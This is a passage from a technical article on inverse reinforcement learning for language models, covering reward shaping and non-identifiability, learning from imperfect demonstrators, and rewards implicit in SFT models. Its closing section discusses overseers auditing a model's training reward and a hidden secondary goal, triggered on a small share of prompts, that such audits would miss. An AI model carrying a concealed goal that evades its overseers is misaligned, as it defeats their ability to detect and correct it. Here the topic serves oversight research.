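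The published correlations appear to pool answers to all prompts. The near-zero figures for SFT may therefore reflect arbitrary offsets between prompts, and an SFT model's probabilities could still contain information about quality. Part of IQ-Learn's correlation may also come from values that distinguish easy prompts from hard ones, which would not help choose between two answers to the same prompt. Correlations computed separately for each prompt would settle both points.

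### Many rewards for one policy

The arbitrary offsets are an example of a general problem. Take any reward $r$ and any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each prefix, and define

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\Phi(s').$$

This change is called potential-based shaping. It raises $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every next token $a$, because the $-\gamma\Phi(s')$ in the reward cancels the rise in the next prefix's value. The optimal policy is the softmax of $Q$, and adding the same number to every entry doesn't change a softmax. All rewards of this form therefore have the same optimal policy, so no amount of expert data can distinguish between them. Kang proves this and cites work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar for the converse, that two rewards leading to the same policy in the same environment differ only by shaping.

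For example, suppose experts describe the sky in exactly two words, with the probabilities below. All three rewards make the experts' policy optimal with $\gamma = 1$ and an entropy bonus of weight 1.

| Prefix | Next token | Expert's probability | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | light | 0.8 | −0.22 | −2.22 | 0.18 |
| (nothing) | dark | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.70 |
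| light | blue | 0.9 | −0.11 | 1.89 | 0.40 |
| light | grey | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.30 | −1.80 |
| dark | blue | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| dark | grey | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.70 |

Reward A is the expert's log-probability. Reward B sets $\Phi$ to 2 after "light", which subtracts 2 from the reward for "light" and adds 2 to the reward for the following word. Someone comparing only the first words' rewards would conclude from A that the expert prefers "light" and from B that the expert prefers "dark". Another reward in the same family gives nothing for the first word and the whole reward for the second, much as a verifier would.

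Reward C has the smallest average squared reward on the expert's tokens of any member of the family, so it has the lowest IQ-Learn penalty. (The full method would also shift the probabilities slightly, as in the earlier yes/no example.) C divides the low total for "dark blue" equally between the two words, whatever the expert actually objected to. Kang shows that the other terms of the IQ-Learn objective are the same for every $\Phi$, so the penalty alone determines which reward in the family is selected. The selection therefore depends only on the size of the rewards and is not evidence about the expert's real reward.

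GAIL's final discriminator doesn't provide a reward either, because when the policy matches the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs 50% everywhere and its logit is zero.

Economists get a unique reward by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every state. In a classic study of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine. For text, the natural choice would be the end marker, because the value after it is zero. If ending the response always earned a reward of zero, the value of every prefix would be $v(s) = -\log\pi(\text{end}\mid s)$, and all the other rewards would follow. But then stopping mid-sentence would earn the same immediate reward as stopping after a complete answer, which is unlikely to be what a demonstrator wants.

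With $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ zero after the end marker, shaping adds the same amount, $\Phi(x)$, to the total reward of every answer to a prompt, so the difference between two answers' totals is the same for every reward in the family. In the example, A and B give the same four totals, and C adds 0.90 to each. Demonstrations therefore determine how much better one complete answer is than another for the same prompt, provided the expert follows the assumed model. They don't determine which token deserves the credit, or how answers to different prompts compare.

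### Demonstrators who make mistakes

That proviso is strong, because the expert must be optimal apart from the randomness that the entropy bonus allows. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. For each demonstrator, the developer declares an upper bound $\epsilon$ on how far the demonstrator's expected reward falls below the best possible. The feasible reward set contains every reward consistent with all these bounds.

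Suppose a demonstrator chooses answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. If the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, the demonstrator's average reward is 0.4 below the best policy's. If the rewards are reversed, the shortfall is 0.6. If the developer declares that the shortfall is at most 0.5, only the first reward function is consistent with that bound. A bound of 0.7 allows both and a bound of 0.3 excludes both, so a developer who overestimates the demonstrator can rule out the true reward.

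If the bounds are correct, each new demonstrator can only narrow the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set approaches the rewards for which the true expert is optimal if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the expert. They also prove that demonstrators who are all far from optimal can be enough if their mistakes differ, so that for every badly wrong reward there is a demonstrator whose bound excludes it.

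As in ordinary IRL, the set always includes a constant reward. To choose a more useful reward, Kim and colleagues select the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be worse, such as the pretrained model.

One experiment tested the idea on arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "multiply". Each of five artificial demonstrators could use one tool correctly and wrote a dummy call for the other four. Qwen2.5-1.5B, with an extra output layer, learned from these demonstrations to score responses. It scored a perfect response above one with a small error 70% of the time on average, rising from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. Maximum-entropy IRL did so only 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

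The maximum-entropy method learns to prefer the dummy call because it gives high rewards to frequent behaviour, and when all five demonstrators are included, four of them write the dummy call for any given tool. SFT on the pooled data would have the same problem. However, the experiment is small and its errors are unusually regular. Kim and colleagues did not train a policy on the learned reward, and they acknowledge that developers often won't know the bounds. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring validation performance.

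### Does SFT already contain a reward?

If the log-probability of the expert is a valid reward, then an SFT model, which estimates that log-probability, already provides one. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues take this view and use the model's reward for further training. Their starting point is the equivalence described earlier between SFT and IQ-Learn without a penalty. The soft-optimality identity then gives

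$$\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a_t\mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t),$$

so the log-probability is a shaped version of the reward, with the same optimal policy. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by another route, but their theorem equates logits with Q-values only up to an unknown term for each prefix. To read values from the logits, they have to assume that this term varies less between prefixes than the values do.

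Li and colleagues also try to show that the recovered reward is reliable. They bound its error by the policy's error divided by $\mu$, which measures how strongly curved the reward penalty $\psi$ is. But the equivalence with SFT holds when there is no penalty, where $\mu$ is zero and the bound is infinite. A curved penalty makes the bound finite, but the proof also assumes that the final policy matches the expert exactly, which forces the final reward to be the one that minimises the penalty. For a squared penalty, that reward is zero everywhere, and with an entropy bonus the optimal policy for a zero reward generates random tokens.

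The practical method is more convincing than this proof. As noted earlier, using log-probabilities directly as rewards favours short answers. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probabilities of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

They call the whole procedure Dense-Path REINFORCE, after REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm:

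1. Train a pretrained model by SFT on 100,000 demonstrations, and keep the halfway checkpoint.
2. Starting from the SFT model, generate a response to each prompt in a batch of the same prompts.
3. Compute $\hat r$ for every token, using the two frozen models.
4. Multiply the gradient of each token's log-probability by the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response.
5. Update the policy, then repeat from step 2 with new responses.

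The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each method's answers to the SFT model's, averaged over three sets of instructions. "Reward at the end" uses the same total reward but gives all of it to the last token. "No checkpoint" uses $\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ alone.

| Model | Dense-Path REINFORCE | Reward at the end | No checkpoint | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 59.7% | 47.4% | 53.8% |
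| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.8% | 45.7% | 54.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.3% | 47.9% | 42.5% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.1% | 62.7% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

Dense-Path REINFORCE beats SFT and SPIN on all four models. On MT-Bench, it raises the SFT models' scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points out of 10. These are useful gains from demonstrations alone, although the results have no error bars.

These results don't show that SFT contains a useful reward by itself. Without the checkpoint, the reward meant to explain the demonstrations made every model slightly worse. Theory gives no reason to expect an improvement, since an SFT model is already optimal for its own log-probability when the entropy bonus has a weight of 1. The gain depends on the comparison with the checkpoint, which is close to Sun and van der Schaar's method of comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. This kind of reward can push the model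 past what the demonstrators did, as in the earlier example of polite replies.

In basic REINFORCE, token-level rewards also only reduce the noise in the updates. Giving the whole reward at the end leads to the same average update, because a token can't affect the rewards of the tokens before it. Reducing the noise seems to have mattered greatly for Mistral, but it added only one to three points on the other models.

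Li and colleagues give one example of the rewards locating a mistake. They changed a correct solution to a wage problem so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward. This is encouraging, but the shaping argument means that a low reward on a token does not in general prove that the token is wrong.

### Why the two studies can disagree

The near-zero SFT correlations are compatible with the success of Dense-Path REINFORCE because the two studies measure different quantities. Wulfmeier and colleagues include the values $v$ and compare the totals with task scores. Li and colleagues remove the values, subtract a checkpoint and test whether the result is useful for training, but they don't measure its correlation with quality.

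The studies agree on the one point where they overlap. When Li and colleagues kept the value terms, average win rates fell by two to eight points. They also prove that these terms don't change the average update, so the values read from an SFT model's logits probably just add noise. The same noise could have hidden any relation between the SFT reward and task scores in the other study. If so, Wang and colleagues' assumption about the unknown term is doubtful for those models.

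A direct test would sample several answers to each prompt from an SFT model, rank them once by $\hat r$ and once by log-probability alone, and compare both rankings with task scores. The closest evidence comes from reasoning experiments by Fanconi and colleagues, in which using their learned reward to choose among answers to the same question nearly always beat choosing at random. However, their reward came from a trained discriminator, not an SFT model's logits.

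### Reading a reward to learn what a model was trained for

An overseer may have access to a model but not to the reward its developer used. IRL can estimate a reward by treating the model as the expert and its responses as demonstrations. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this with language models trained with RLHF to be less toxic. They knew the training goal, so they could check the rewards they recovered. The best of these predicted human preferences with about 80% accuracy, and they also used recovered rewards to train new models. They too discuss the problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

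Such a reward can summarise which complete answers a model favours for a given prompt. If the reward uses named features, as PARED's does, an overseer can see, for example, that longer or more cautious answers score higher. But a reward built only from features chosen in advance can't reveal a preference for anything else. An unrestricted reward avoids this limit, but it is little more than the model's log-probabilities in another form, which the overseer still has to interpret.

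We can't tell by inspection whether training rewarded a behaviour for its own sake or for what it leads to. Kang points out that, in general, expert choices reveal which actions look better, but not how much of that advantage comes from immediate reward and how much from future value. For example, an agent that often calls a search tool might be rewarded for each search, or only for the good answers that searching makes possible. Either reward can explain the agent's behaviour perfectly while the tool works. If the tool breaks, calling it is still worthwhile only under the first reward, so observing the agent in both conditions would help to tell the two apart. In ordinary text generation, the rule that appends each token never changes, so an overseer can't run an equivalent experiment.

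A recovered reward can also have high accuracy and still miss a goal entirely. Suppose training gave a model a second goal that affects its answers to 1% of prompts. A recovered reward that misses this goal loses at most one percentage point of accuracy on a representative test set, which would be hard to notice when the best toxicity reward already got 20% of preferences wrong. To find such a goal, an overseer needs responses to the prompts that trigger it, and IRL can't identify those prompts in advance.
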